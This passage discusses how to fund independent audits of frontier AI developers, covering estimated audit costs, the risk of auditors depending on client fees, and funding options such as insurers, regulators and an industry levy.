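Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, and a $5 million audit would cost one ten-thousandth of that. A frontier developer can easily afford this. The harder problem is paying auditors without making them dependent on the companies they check.

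Other professions often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each one. METR avoids this problem by relying on philanthropy, but a permanent system covering every developer would need steadier funding.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of funding for audits. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate information about the risks they cover, but an ordinary liability policy wouldn't pay out just because a developer had exaggerated how much of its research is led by AI. A levy seems more suitable for funding audits of acceleration claims. Whoever collects the levy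 should also assign the auditors, because a developer that could still choose its auditor would have almost as much influence as one that paid for the audit.
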